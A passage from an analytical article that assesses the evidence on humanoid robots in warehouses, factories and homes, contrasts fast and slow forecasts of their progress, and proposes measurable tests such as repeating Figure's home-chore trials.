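| Agility's Digit in warehouses | hundreds of robots picking up and carrying items | Jacobs |
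| UBTech robots in Chinese factories, 2025 | over 100 robots training at 30% to 40% of human efficiency | UBTech |
| Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, May 2026 | one box about every 40 seconds | a visiting journalist |

BMW's pilot lasted ten months, so it is decent evidence that a humanoid can keep doing one repetitive job. The robot moved about 72 parts an hour and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. BMW also put up extra barriers and improved the plant's wireless network, and the totals don't show how often a worker had to step in. At that pace, even a 1% failure rate would mean a failure about every 80 minutes. Figure's 200 hours would be impressive if the robot ran without help, but the total doesn't show how often people stepped in or how many items the robot dropped.

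The report on the Galbot visit is the only one of these in which an outsider timed the robot. Galbot had to train the robot on every new item the warehouse stocked, which is inconvenient for a pharmacy that keeps adding products. The company said newer installations were twice as fast.

A slow robot can still be useful. At 35% of human efficiency, a UBTech robot that worked 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in seven hours. But if a person had to watch it, the company would pay for both the robot and the worker. UBTech described these robots as in training, so they were not yet a replacement for staff.

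Human help is part of the product when humanoids are sold for home use. 1X is selling its NEO robot for $20,000 with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores. This may be a sensible business and a good way to collect data, but NEO sales will be weak evidence of how much housework robots can do alone. Tau Robotics already charges San Franciscans $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid, but that price doesn't show how much the robot does without human help either.

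Shipments are also a poor measure of work. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. A company could double its sales every year by supplying dance shows and other robotics labs. Some of those sales may still help later, because more robots can gather more training data.

### Two years or many

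Developers who expect rapid progress argue that the hardest part of the software already exists, because language models can understand a spoken request and break it into steps. In their view, robots mainly lack reliable hands. OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra to control robots, yet the model can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once a robot can perform dexterous acts reliably, existing AI can chain them into complex jobs. He told The Economist in late 2026 that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble another of its kind.

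The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* is optimistic, opening its argument by saying that workable humanoids "do not look far off". The Spanish version, Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), adds that by one measure, language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. That would be 64-fold growth in a year, but the editorial doesn't name the measure, so the claim should carry very little weight.

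Many roboticists expect a much longer wait. After talking to many of them, Understanding AI concludes that the remaining problems will take many years, maybe decades, to solve. Robots still lack reliable hands, which could still be hard to build even if they are the last missing part. Broadband Breakfast's *Robots Edging Toward Real-World Deployment* (2026) covers a January 2026 panel where Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, said there was a long way to go to match the human hand. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said customers typically need two to three years to get used to working with robots. His company planned to test its humanoid in factories in 2026 and deploy it in 2028.

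The two sides also disagree about whether planning and movement can be separated. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, wants robotics companies to build skills that last five to ten minutes and leave longer plans to general AI models. Understanding AI objects that people often change a plan because of something they learn with their hands. For example, a person assembling a cabinet may find a stripped screw and decide to fit the door before the shelf. If the planning model gets no information about the screw, the robot may fail to assemble the cabinet even if its skills and plans are good. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes of its own work, which is too short for many jobs of this kind.

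Their forecasts differ less than their wording suggests. The Economist's editorial predicts the first million humanoids in American homes within 5 to 15 years, which is compatible with "many years". The outliers are forecasts such as Gajewski's, and Elon Musk's suggestion that Tesla could be making a million robots a year by 2030. FEV Consulting, which advises robot makers, expects about a million humanoids at work worldwide in 2035.

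Repeating Figure's test would help settle the matter. Suppose a home robot needs to succeed in 99% of trials. Its failure rate would have to fall from 44% to 1%, which takes about five and a half halvings. If failures halve every four months, that takes less than two years, and success in new homes should reach about 94% after one year. If they halve once a year, success would be only 78% after one year, and reaching 99% would take more than five years. Another 420 trials should be enough to tell 94% from 78%, provided that the homes are new and the rules stay the same.

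Even 94% on three familiar chores would be weak support for the optimists if a fourth chore still took weeks of training. They would have a much better case if robots learned new tasks from a few minutes of demonstration, or if Galbot's machines could handle new boxes without retraining. Their case would also be stronger if companies published how often people stepped in, and the hourly rate fell as they added robots and sites. The slower view would gain support if robots kept needing data from each new building, or if the service still relied on remote operators year after year. Holson's second list is also a useful test, because anyone can check whether a robot has completed a task such as catching the egg.
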